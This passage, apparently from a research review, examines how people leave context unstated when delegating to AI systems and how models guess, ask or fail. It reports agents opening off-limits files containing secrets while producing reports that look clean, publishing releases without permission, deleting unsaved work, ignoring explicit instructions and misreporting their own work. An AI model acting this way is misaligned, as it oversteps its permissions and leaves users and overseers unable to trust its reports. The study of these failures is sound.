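Early comparisons of how people talk to humans and to language models were very small. *Beyond Prompts* (2024) had eight participants in four pairs. In each pair, one person worked on a task such as choosing a gift, once with GPT-4 and once with the other person, who could also use GPT-4. The human assistants asked users what they needed, why they had said something and what they thought of a suggestion. Users gave more context in reply and sometimes volunteered more. They rarely did so with GPT-4, which rarely asked questions.

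These were initial results, and the medium may explain part of the difference, because users could speak to the human assistant but had to type to GPT-4. The study still suggests that how much people reveal depends on both how their partner behaves and what they believe about that partner. Current systems may ask more questions than GPT-4 did, so the comparison is mostly of historical interest.

Later work has used more data but measured narrower things. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared customers' messages to human agents with customers' messages to chatbots based on language models. A language model scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The messages to human agents scored 14.5 per cent higher for politeness and 5.3 per cent higher for grammar, but the two sets did not differ significantly in how informative or explicit they were. These customers did not spell things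 out for the chatbot as the professionals had done.

The scores can't show whether customers left out more for one than for the other. The model that assigned them was given only the message, so it could rate whether the request looked clear but not whether it matched what the customer wanted. The manager's sentence about Thursday might score quite well by this measure.

Short messages to a chatbot are also hard to interpret, because they could mean that people trust it to fill the gaps or that they don't think a longer message would help. Wu and Cai's model allows for both. As a speaker's opinion of a partner's ability falls, the speaker first adds detail. Below some point, extra detail would improve the chance of being understood too little to be worth the effort, so the speaker returns to the shortest message. The studies Wu and Cai review don't test this prediction.

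Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, measured whether the partner understood. In each pair, partners took turns describing abstract figures made of simple shapes while the other tried to pick the right figure from a grid. Each pair was two people, a person and GPT-5, or two copies of GPT-5. The researchers kept data from 109 people, who each played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether the choice had been right. They didn't tell people what kind of partner they had, but 83 per cent of those playing with GPT-5 believed it was an AI system.

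| Partners | Correct choices, first ten rounds | Correct choices, last ten rounds | Average length of description, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 words |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 words |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 words |

People wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for other people, yet pairs of a person and GPT-5 were the least accurate. This doesn't show that the longer descriptions failed, because the accuracy figures also include the rounds in which GPT-5 described and the person chose. People may have written more because earlier rounds had gone badly, or because GPT-5's own descriptions were long.

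A second experiment gives better evidence that length was not the main problem. Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to write short descriptions based on comparisons, such as "leaping dancer", as people tend to do. Descriptions in the mixed pairs became about as short as those between two people, but accuracy improved only slightly and remained well below the human level. The researchers suggest that partners need compatible ways of seeing the figures, and that copying a human style doesn't provide them. The manager has a harder problem in one respect, because both partners in this game could see all the figures, while the manager knows things that the AI system doesn't.

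### A test that still seems to be missing

None of this directly tests whether people make the same mistake with an AI system. Researchers would need to ask people to predict how well a system will understand their request, let it carry out the request, and compare the result with the prediction. No such experiment seems to have been published, although a limited search of recent preprints could have missed one. The claim that people overestimate what an AI system understands is therefore an inference from studies of human listeners.

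In the closest study, *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people wrote instructions to give a chatbot a personality and predicted how strongly the instructions would bring out traits such as empathy. The researchers compared these predictions with measurements of activity inside the model. For all fifteen traits they could analyse, people who predicted more of a trait tended to get more of it, but the predicted levels differed significantly from the measured ones for eleven. So people have some idea of what their instructions will do, but misjudge how much. This is only indirect evidence about unstated context, because the study looked at personality traits rather than whether a chatbot leaves out the right interviews, for example, and it measured activity inside the model rather than judging the finished work.

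A proper test would be fairly easy to run. Participants could learn a list of conditions for a deliverable, then write a request without looking at the list. They would predict how many of the conditions the AI system would meet, and how many a human stranger would meet from the same request. If participants overestimated both to the same degree, they would be making the same mistake with an AI system. If they predicted the AI system's results accurately but its work still missed conditions, something other than overconfidence would be the cause.

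### Memory and growing trust

Many AI systems can now carry information from one conversation to the next, which makes it harder for people to judge what the system knows. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found that users had very different ideas of how this memory works. Some believed a system remembers things only within a single conversation. Others thought of its memory as an extension of its training data, and many acknowledged they didn't understand it.

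A manager who wrongly thinks the system forgets everything will waste a little time repeating facts, and may not realise that it is still using an old instruction. A manager who wrongly thinks it remembers a conversation about the March interviews will leave them out of the request. With the invented figures used earlier, and a system that asks only one time in ten, leaving them out saves time only if the system has more than about a 99 per cent chance of remembering the fact and applying it. The study of users' beliefs didn't measure what they leave out, so how memory features change people's requests remains an open question.

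Long use could have a similar effect. Petridis and colleagues suggest that people may move from detailed instructions to broad goals as an AI system earns their trust, much as managers do with new employees. They offer this as a hypothesis for studies that follow the same users over time. If they are right, the second expectation may describe early use, and the first may become more accurate later.

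A manager can reasonably explain less to an employee who has done good work for a year, because the employee has usually learned a lot about the business by then. An AI system can produce good summaries from complete requests for a year without gaining any context for the next one. If the manager treats that record as a sign of shared context, the requests may get shorter even though the system has no more background than it had on the first day.

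## What does an AI system do with what was left unsaid?

A finished summary has to settle every condition the manager left unstated. It has some length, it either names customers or doesn't, and it either draws on the March interviews or leaves them out. If the request doesn't settle one of these points and the AI system doesn't ask, the system makes the choice itself, and that choice is its *default*.

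A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next piece of text, given everything it has received so far. What counts as likely depends on training, first on a very large body of text and then on replies that people or automatic checks have scored. Since people with many different intents could have written the manager's request, a simplified picture of the result is

P(*summary* | *request*) = Σ P(*intent* | *request*) × P(*summary* | *intent*, *request*),

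where the sum runs over every intent that fits the request. The first factor is how common an intent is among people who write such a sentence, so far as training reflects this. The model doesn't have to list the intents for the formula to describe roughly what comes out. An intent therefore carries weight because it is typical, however much or little the manager cares about it. Many people who ask for a summary want something short, but few want some of the interviews left out.

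The system may have information beyond the request itself. If one of the interview files contains a note that the March round is void, a careful system could find it. The hardest facts to account for are those that appear nowhere in the material the system can read.

### What systems guess well

Current systems often fill gaps correctly. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had three models play a block-building game in which the instructions sometimes omitted a colour or a number. A speaker might ask for a stack of three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" beside it, and most people would make those blue as well. When the speaker could be relied on to mean this, GPT-5.1 filled the gap as expected in 98 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 92.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 88.8, though none of them had been shown examples or told the rule.

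In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) found that larger models came closer than smaller ones to people's readings of indirect remarks, such as "I don't know how to start this assignment" meant as a request for help. People also rated replies as more relevant when the researchers prompted the model to consider the implied intent. So the professionals who expected an AI system to follow every instruction literally were too pessimistic, at least about hints of this kind.

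The hints in these studies are in the words or in very common habits of speech. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested a wider range of omissions. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that stated some requirements and left out others, and checked whether the output met each one. In 41.1 per cent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98 per cent of the time.

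The success rate was 70.7 per cent for requirements about format, such as opening with an overview, but 22.9 per cent for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. Yang and colleagues think developers have probably trained these formatting habits into the models because nearly everyone wants them. The rule about March applies only in certain circumstances, and is more obscure than most such requirements.

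Stronger models guessed better. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, met unstated requirements about a fifth more often than the weakest of the three models. All three are now old, so the 41.1 per cent figure probably understates what current systems can do with requirements like these. But Yang and colleagues chose requirements that many people would share, and even a better model can't infer a fact without evidence.

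A correct default can also disappear when a model is updated. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, accuracy fell by more than 20 points on 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One small update to GPT-4o made it 48 per cent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A manager who has always received one-page summaries without asking for them may get three pages after an update, even if the requests stay the same.

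### Five guesses at once

The earlier figure of 33 per cent for getting all five settled facts right was based on the receiver having the same chance of guessing each one. The evidence on defaults suggests that some are easier to guess than others. The chances below are invented, but they follow the broad pattern in that evidence, with format the easiest to guess and the special exception the hardest.

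| Fact | Invented chance of a correct guess | Chance that all five are right if the manager states only this fact |
|---|---|---|
| One page long | 0.9 | 2.0% |
| For the finance director | 0.5 | 3.6% |
| To help decide whether to drop the product | 0.4 | 4.5% |
| No customers' names | 0.5 | 3.6% |
| No March interviews | 0.2 | 9.0% |

If the guesses are independent and the manager states none of the facts, the chance that all five are right is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.018, or about 2 per cent. The system still gets an average of 2.5 facts right, so a typical summary would be half right and might look like a reasonable attempt with some odd choices.

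As before, the guesses wouldn't be independent. If a system that worked out the purpose always worked out the reader too, the chance would double to 3.6 per cent. But no connection between the guesses could raise it above the chance of the least likely guess, which is 20 per cent, for leaving out the March interviews.

So the manager should state the fact a stranger would be least likely to guess. Mentioning March makes success five times as likely, but mentioning the length barely changes the odds. People don't seem to choose this way. Yang and colleagues found that models met 65.2 per cent of the requirements in developers' existing prompts even when the prompt left them out, so much of what the developers wrote asked for things they would have got anyway.

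None of these figures covers the recommendation. The system will either write one or not, and the manager may then mistake the system's choice for their own.

### Why the result looks finished

A deliverable doesn't normally show which of its features the person asked for and which the system chose. If the system includes March in a summary by default, the summary reads the same whether or not the manager wanted March included.

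Huang and colleagues give an extreme example from AM-Bench, the test of ambiguous and missing information described earlier. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model wrote a report on website access logs twelve times, six with complete instructions and six with unclear rules about what it could open. In five of the twelve runs, it opened material the task had put off limits, including some that held secrets. All twelve reports were identical, byte for byte, so someone who checked only the report would have found nothing wrong with any of the runs.

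The manager might try to check whether the system guessed by submitting the request several times and comparing the summaries. Researchers use the same idea to find unclear programming tasks, assuming that an unclear request will produce varied answers. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested that assumption and found that it often fails.

One of Richter and Papadakis's tasks asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Each time they asked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a program that returned the largest number, whole or decimal. The task's author had wanted the largest whole number. Richter and Papadakis treat two programs as the same interpretation if they give the same output for every test input. When all the programs a model writes for a task share one interpretation, they say the model has *collapsed*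 onto it. The collapse is benign if that interpretation is the intended one and detrimental if it isn't. They point out that someone who doesn't already know what the task's author wanted can't tell which kind of collapse has occurred.

Detrimental collapse affected about 10 per cent of tasks in MBPP, a standard set of beginners' programming problems. When the researchers used versions with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, the rate rose to over 50 per cent. The rise is better evidence of the effect of unclear wording than the original rate, because the altered tasks differed only in their descriptions. Some of the original 10 per cent may have other causes, since a model that makes the same plain mistake every time also counts as collapsed.

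A few repetitions prove little. By the formula Richter and Papadakis use, the manager would need 29 matching summaries in a row to be 95 per cent confident that no more than one in ten further attempts would differ. Even then, the manager would know only that the system was consistent.

AI systems sometimes produce different results when they attempt the same unclear task more than once. In AM-Bench, DeepSeek's V4 Flash model succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.9 per cent of the unclear tasks, but succeeded all three times on only 11 per cent. Differences between attempts are therefore a useful warning that the request left something open, although consistent results don't guarantee that it was clear.

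### Why guessing pays better than asking

An AI system could avoid many bad guesses by asking questions, but training may discourage this. Suppose a grader reads a request and one reply, and gives one point for an acceptable finished answer and zero for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being acceptable earns *p* points on average, while a question earns zero. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is only 2 per cent. Training that repeatedly strengthens the higher-scoring replies will then produce a system that guesses instead of asking.

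The grader doesn't know the unstated conditions either, which makes this worse. Someone who reads the manager's request without knowing the manager has no reason to object to a tidy summary that includes March. For that grader, *p* might be close to one, although the manager would reject the document. Training of this kind therefore can't correct wrong guesses about those conditions.

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) make a similar argument about tests of coding agents. Most such tests score the first program an agent writes and can't reward a good question, so they encourage agents to guess. Li, Wu and Chang infer this incentive from how the tests work and don't measure how any company trains its models. Developers can also score whole conversations and reward useful questions.

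In a second experiment with the block-building game, Bila and colleagues tested how models behave when the scoring allows questions. A correct structure earned ten points, a wrong one lost ten, and a question lost five but always received a correct answer. Asking therefore earned 10 − 5 = 5 points. A guess with a chance *p* of being right earned 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points on average, which is more than five only when *p* is above 0.75.

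Each model worked with two speakers in turn. Each speaker gave twenty instructions, twelve of them incomplete. The natural guess was always right for "Pragmatic Pia", so the best policy was never to ask. For "Literal Lisa", it was right only four times in twelve. Guessing lost an average of 3.3 points each time, so the best policy was always to ask. The models had to learn how to treat each speaker from feedback after each structure.

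| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 almost never asked questions, while the other two models questioned both speakers at about the same rate. Yet in the first experiment, where the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and couldn't ask questions, all three were less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than Pia's. The gap was largest for GPT-5.1, at 0.6 points, so evidently a model that gives a lower confidence rating doesn't always ask a question when it can.

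People did adjust how often they asked questions, though the comparison is rough. Half the sample, 40 participants, asked at least one question. They asked about 37.1 per cent of Lisa's instructions and 27.5 per cent of Pia's, although they never received an answer.

The results also suggest that language models can ask questions. In a pilot where asking carried no penalty, the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction. But those instructions had obvious gaps, and the rules of the game offered questions as an option. The manager's request has no obvious gap and doesn't offer that option.

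### How seldom agents ask, and how badly

In ordinary conversations, language models do little of the checking that Clark and Brennan describe. Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied conversation logs, including some from Bing Chat, and sorted messages by acts such as acknowledging, following up, clarifying and repairing. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, summarise the main finding as that the models started grounding far less often than people did, and that early failures predicted trouble later in the conversation.

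The labels came from a small model, GPT-4o mini, and weren't perfect. The conversations used to check them contained only seven examples of clarifying, so any precise rate for clarifying questions is doubtful. But labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one reported.

AM-Bench has newer data on agents doing whole tasks. The table shows how often they asked a question. The gains, in percentage points, come from the earlier estimates of how well the agents would have done with answers.

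| What was unclear | Runs with a question, ambiguous | Runs with a question, missing | Estimated gain, ambiguous | Estimated gain, missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.2% | 31.8% | 6.6 | 24.1 |
| Context | 11.7% | 15.6% | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Constraints | 5.8% | 4.9% | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Agents asked most often when the goal was missing, but still in fewer than a third of those runs. One such request included a file's location and rules about what not to open, but not what to do with the file. Agents asked least about missing constraints, which also led them to finish the job but break a rule. The estimated gains from asking are generous because they assume that one question would recover all the missing information.

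In the published example of a missing constraint, a meeting-scheduling task, the researchers deleted the ban on opening certain protected material and also told the agent to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful". That added instruction invites the agent to break the unstated rule. If other tasks had similar wording, the results for missing constraints exaggerate how often an agent would break a rule that nobody had mentioned. The results are still relevant to the manager, whose request for a summary of "the customer interviews" more or less invites the system to use the March interviews.

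The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full instructions, but came fourth and fifth out of five on average across the unclear versions. The harness, which is the software around the model, also mattered. Agents running in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6 per cent of unclear runs, compared with between 8.5 and 10.7 per cent for the other three. So the people who build harnesses have some influence over how often a model asks instead of guessing.

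Agents that stopped didn't always ask for what was missing. In one pairing of model and harness, 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal ended without finishing the task or breaking a rule, but the agent asked a question in only 55 of those.

An agent that recognises a problem can still respond poorly. Li and colleagues describe three ways coding agents fail to clarify an unclear request. In *assumptive generation*, the agent ignores the gap and builds on the likeliest reading. In *generic querying*, it asks something like "Can you provide more details?" without saying which details. With *hallucinated constraints*, it makes up a condition, such as the data already being sorted, and carries on.

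Li and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'". A coding version of GPT-5 asked whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, in which direction. CodeLlama, a much older model, sorted the list in ascending order without asking. They call this the silent failure and found it the most common kind when agents had only one turn, even though they had told every agent to ask about unclear requests and not to guess. The scores in *ClarEval* are harder to rely on. For instance, the text and the table give different results for the same model on missing goals (0.945 and 0.830). The three kinds of failure don't depend on those scores.

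All three could happen to the manager. If the system includes March in the summary without comment, that is assumptive generation. If it asks, "Is there anything else I should know?", the manager will probably say no, for the same reason they didn't mention March in the request. Asking whether to use all the interviews would be much more likely to bring March to mind.

The third failure may be less harmful than Li and colleagues suggest. A system that writes "I have assumed that all the interviews are valid" avoids asking, but it shows the manager exactly what to correct. This helps only if the manager reads that line before sending the summary on.

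### Does working together help?

People who work together repeatedly come to need fewer words. An AI system that did the same could make up for what some short requests leave out. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 89 pairs, in which each partner was either a person or GPT-5.2. The pairs matched pictures of baskets, which have no obvious names. The describer saw twelve baskets in a particular order and described them in a text chat. The matcher had the same twelve plus four extras, and tried to put the right ones in the same order. Both could write as much as they liked. Each pair did this four times, with the same baskets in a new order each time.

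| Describer | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round one | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | below 80% | −1.1 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |

Human pairs improved while saying less. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket by the third round, and another referred to "the one we worked hard on last time". GPT-5.2 began well as a describer, since long, careful descriptions suit partners who have no shared references yet. But it kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked, and sometimes went through the baskets in the wrong order. Some human matchers tried asking it questions, then gave up.

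GPT-5.2 had the full record of the conversation throughout, so lost information can't explain the decline. The result fits that of Jones and colleagues, whose mixed pairs also did worst, but here partners could question each other in a real conversation. As a matcher, GPT-5.2 constantly asked for confirmation, whether or not there was any doubt.

The experiment is weaker evidence about current systems than the size of the decline suggests. Zeng and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning to keep replies quick, and newer models have since replaced it. They also ran at most two games per setting between two copies of GPT-5.2 with reasoning on. Accuracy in the last round was between 91.7 and 100 per cent, compared with 76.6 per cent in the main experiment. Zeng and colleagues see no sign of growing common ground in these games because accuracy didn't rise steadily. But pairs that start with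 eleven or twelve of the twelve baskets right have almost no room to improve, so the games can't show whether common ground grew. They do suggest that switching off reasoning caused much of the decline between two copies. Zeng and colleagues didn't test a reasoning model with a human partner, the combination closest to the manager's.

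## How often does real work miss the user's intent, and why?

Most of the experiments on AI systems described so far used tasks designed by researchers, who often removed a fact on purpose. These experiments show how much a missing fact can harm the result, but not how often people leave out something that matters in their own work. Measuring how often this happens requires records of real tasks, and most of the detailed records come from software development.

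*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, AI systems that read and change software files and run commands. The sessions came from 1,639 public projects and ran from September 2024 to April 2026. Some developers used an agent inside their code editor, while others gave it jobs from the command line, where agents tend to work on larger tasks with less supervision.

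### Counting complaints

Tang and colleagues counted an episode only when the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back, so their count leaves out cases where the developer quietly deleted an unwanted result.

A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes, supporting each with quotations. In a second pass it rejected almost half, leaving 16,118. It rejected some because the developer hadn't complained about the agent's supposed mistake, and others because the agent might have done the supposedly skipped job outside the recorded conversation. Two experts then checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93 per cent genuine.

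GPT-5.4 also labelled each episode by what went wrong, why, what the consequences were and whether anyone fixed it. On 100 episodes, its labels matched experts' labels 84 per cent of the time for what went wrong but only 72 per cent for the cause. The experts themselves agreed on the cause in only 65 per cent of cases before discussion, so the figures for causes are less precise than their two decimal places imply.

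On average, there were about 13 episodes per 100 developer messages in editors and 5 per 100 on the command line.

| What the agent did | Share of the 16,118 episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.56% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% |
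| Ran a command wrongly | 2.87% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because an episode could have more than one label.

In one case of misread intent, a developer working on a page of popular memes asked an agent, "could we paginate?" The agent made more memes load as the reader scrolled down, and called this pagination. The developer noticed the problem only when trying to use the page, and asked how to get to the next page. The agent replied that there was no need to. "Paginate" can loosely cover both continuous scrolling and separate pages.

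### Ignored instructions and unclear ones

Tang and colleagues traced 44.10 per cent of the misread-intent episodes to an underspecified request, or about 12 per cent of all episodes (0.2695 × 0.4410 ≈ 0.119). Underspecified requests also contributed to other kinds of failure, bringing their share of all episodes to 15.36 per cent.

Failure to follow a clear instruction accounted for far more, at 36.49 per cent. One developer asked for a minimal database change to allow blanks in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration. Other agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop. Much of the trouble therefore comes from agents ignoring what people said, and more context wouldn't obviously prevent it. The manager, for example, could write "leave out the March interviews" and still find them in the summary.

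It is less certain that agents ignore instructions more often than they miss unstated conditions. The method favours failures that people complain about, and developers can easily complain about an ignored instruction because they can point to it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their logs capture broken constraints more completely than, for example, small coding errors that developers fix themselves. They also couldn't determine the cause of 26.85 per cent of episodes. If underspecified requests caused all of those, their share would rise from about 15 to 42 per cent.

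The labels also blur the distinction between missing an unstated condition and ignoring an instruction. In Tang and colleagues' example of a broken constraint, a developer wanted people to be able to log in without a password, and the agent's changes destroyed existing user data. Tang and colleagues say the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss became visible. The first loss therefore looks more like a missed, unstated condition, since few people would write "don't delete our users" in a request about passwords. But the agent tried to make a similar change after the developer complained, which is much closer to ignoring an instruction.

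Another developer asked why one slide in a presentation was in landscape format. The agent assumed this was a mistake and changed the slides' shape, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape. Tang and colleagues attribute this episode to the agent exceeding its task, which is fair because the developer had only asked a question. But the agent also didn't know which format the developer wanted, so a count of underspecified requests leaves out at least some cases where unstated context mattered.

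### What the errors cost and who fixed them

In 90.50 per cent of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44 per cent caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In some of the worst cases, agents published a release without permission or deleted work that the developer hadn't saved to the project's history. The severity labels are the least reliable, matching the experts' only 64 per cent of the time, but hard-to-reverse damage was also rare in a sample of the sessions analysed by a different model.

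The logs seldom show how an episode ended, because developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a fix. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 1,504 episodes, or 9.33 per cent. In 91.49 per cent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.52 per cent, and the agent corrected itself without prompting in 2.99 per cent.

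Agents probably correct themselves more often than these figures indicate, because mistakes they fixed before the developer said anything usually drew no complaint and so weren't counted. Cases where developers took over without saying so are also missing. The figures do show that once a developer had noticed a problem, the repair usually depended on the developer pointing it out.

Episodes became less common between February 2025 and April 2026. The fitted trend is a drop of nearly 10 episodes per 100 messages over a year, although part of this may reflect a shift to command-line agents, which had fewer episodes per message throughout. Broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes. The share involving misread intent showed no clear trend within either kind of tool.

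### Why another count is nine times higher

Some of Tang and colleagues' sessions came from the dataset in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which consists of logs that developers agreed to share. It has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, developers pushed back after about 46 per cent of their messages, or 50.2 per cent including the times they interrupted the agent. Tang and colleagues' rate for command-line agents was about a ninth of that.

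Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what the researchers counted. Baumann and colleagues counted every message that corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, including messages that only supplied missing information. Tang and colleagues grouped related messages into episodes and left out any that hadn't materially held up the work. A developer who needed four messages to get a button right could add four to the first count, but only one or none to the second.

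Neither figure measures how often agents miss what people mean, because some pushback is about plain bugs and some comes from people who have changed their minds. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to classify sessions by the developer's behaviour, and found that the developer changed the goal partway through in 5 to 8 per cent of them. In a log, a manager who decides against a recommendation only after seeing a draft would look much the same as one whose instructions the system had misread.

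The agents rarely tried to clarify users' intent in advance. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns, and developers pushed back roughly fifteen times as often.

Baumann and colleagues also found that 59.4 per cent of the lines the agents wrote ended up in a *commit*, the version a developer saves to the project's history. Developers deleted most of the rest. Some of the deleted code may have done exactly what the developer wanted at the time, such as a quick test that was no longer needed, so the uncommitted share is not a measure of missed intent.

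In the first data release, from April 2026, only 44.3 per cent of the code survived. Agents may have improved since then, but the number of projects also rose from 205 to 707, and the mix of agents changed. Survival was higher, at 65.0 per cent, in sessions where the agent had written virtually all of the committed code. Baumann and colleagues point out that this code may have been better, or developers may have checked it less carefully.

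### Failures that nobody mentions

Both datasets miss much of the work that people abandon. The software behind SWE-chat shares a session's log only when the developer commits something, so a session may leave no trace if the developer threw away all its output. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 20 per cent of all sessions and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 58.6.

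Most failures in ordinary chatbot conversations may go unmentioned. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. In 79 per cent of the failures they identified, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. One of their categories (definition reprinted in *A paradox of AI fluency*, 2026) includes cases where an AI system responds to its own interpretation of a request instead of what the user intended. When Potts and Sudhof replaced the original 2024 replies with replies from three newer models, they found far fewer failures, but the great majority were still invisible.

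If 79 per cent of coding agents' failures were also invisible, Tang and colleagues would have seen only about one in five. The true proportion is probably different, since a crash is harder to overlook than a slightly wrong answer. Even the 79 per cent can't include every invisible failure, because Potts and Sudhof could examine only the conversations. If their collection included the manager's conversation, they might count the summary as a success, because nothing in the conversation would show that the March interviews were void.

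### What experienced developers know but haven't written down

Another way to study unstated context is to watch people who have a lot of it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, listed 246 real tasks. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI tools on.

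Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI tools. The developers had expected the tools to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed that the tools had cut it by 20 per cent. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five, including the developers' undocumented knowledge of their projects.

One developer said that the AI behaved like a new contributor and made changes in the wrong places. Another said they knew a line of code had to stay because of an odd backwards-compatibility case. The model had no way of knowing this, and the developer found such knowledge very hard to pass on. The manager's knowledge of the March interviews was similar, except that the manager could explain it in a sentence. Developers can write down some of what they know in instruction files for an agent, but only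 if they realize the agent needs it.

The evidence on unwritten knowledge consists of remarks like these, some of which the researchers prompted with pointed questions. Developers also lost more time on the kinds of task they already knew well, which fits the explanation because they would have had the most unwritten knowledge there. But they would also have been faster without help on those tasks, so the tools had less to offer them. Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single explanation, and the trial can't show how much of the 19 per cent slowdown came from missing context.

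The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR (2026) reported on a later trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks with AI took an estimated 18 per cent less time for the original group and 4 per cent less for the newcomers, but both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no change. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. METR therefore considers the data unreliable, but thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than they had a year before.

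In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), people believed AI tools had raised the value of their work, with median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the original trial had been. Neither the later trial nor the survey measured unwritten knowledge. Tools can save people time overall and still get wrong the parts of their work that depend on unwritten facts.

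### Office work, writing and design

Much less evidence exists about the kind of task the manager is delegating. The closest evidence comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test that covers 44 occupations. Its tasks come from the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a deliverable such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other professionals compare the AI system's version with a human expert's without being told which is which.

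The main test is of little use for studying unstated context, because its requests are precise and complete. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge or on talking to other people. They acknowledge that working out what a task involves often takes effort in real life.

A further test therefore used requests cut to an average of 42 per cent of their original length. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format the deliverable should take. GPT-5 did worse on these and struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

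This supports the idea that missing context harms office work too, but the test used only one model, which newer ones have since replaced. It also removed the format and the advice on how to approach the problem at the same time. Losing the format leaves the system unsure what the person wants, but losing the advice makes the work harder even if the goal is clear. The manager's five facts all describe what the summary should be, so a test that removed only such facts would be more informative.

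Even when requests were complete, systems often failed to follow them. Across the four models whose losses Patwardhan and colleagues analysed, this was the most common reason experts preferred the human's work, although GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. The overall pattern resembles the one in coding. However, the test can't settle whether ignored instructions or missed unstated requirements are the bigger problem in offices, because its requests stated almost everything and left hardly any unstated requirements to miss.

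GDPval also gives an idea of what a poor deliverable costs. Suppose a professional asks a model for a deliverable, reviews it, and does the whole job again if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the time for the review, *w* is the chance that the deliverable is good enough and *H* is the time a person needs to do the job alone. In GDPval, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and experts preferred its work to the human's 39 per cent of the time. Using that as *w*, the expected time is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11 per cent.

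The saving disappears if *w* falls below about 28 per cent, since (4.5 + 109) / 404 ≈ 0.28. Missing context could therefore turn a modest saving into a loss without making most of the work any worse. The calculation understates the saving because people can usually correct a flawed draft instead of starting again. But it also assumes that the review catches every serious problem, which overstates the saving.

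No study comparable to Tang and colleagues' seems to exist for office work, writing or design. Software developers leave unusually good records, including the request, the agent's work, the complaints and the version they finally kept, but a manager who rewrites half of a summary normally leaves no record for researchers to collect. The developers in these studies are also unusual because they are early adopters who agreed to make their logs public. The share of office requests that fail because of something the person never said is therefore unknown, and the 15 per cent figure from coding isn't a safe substitute.

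## How far does a fuller written brief help?

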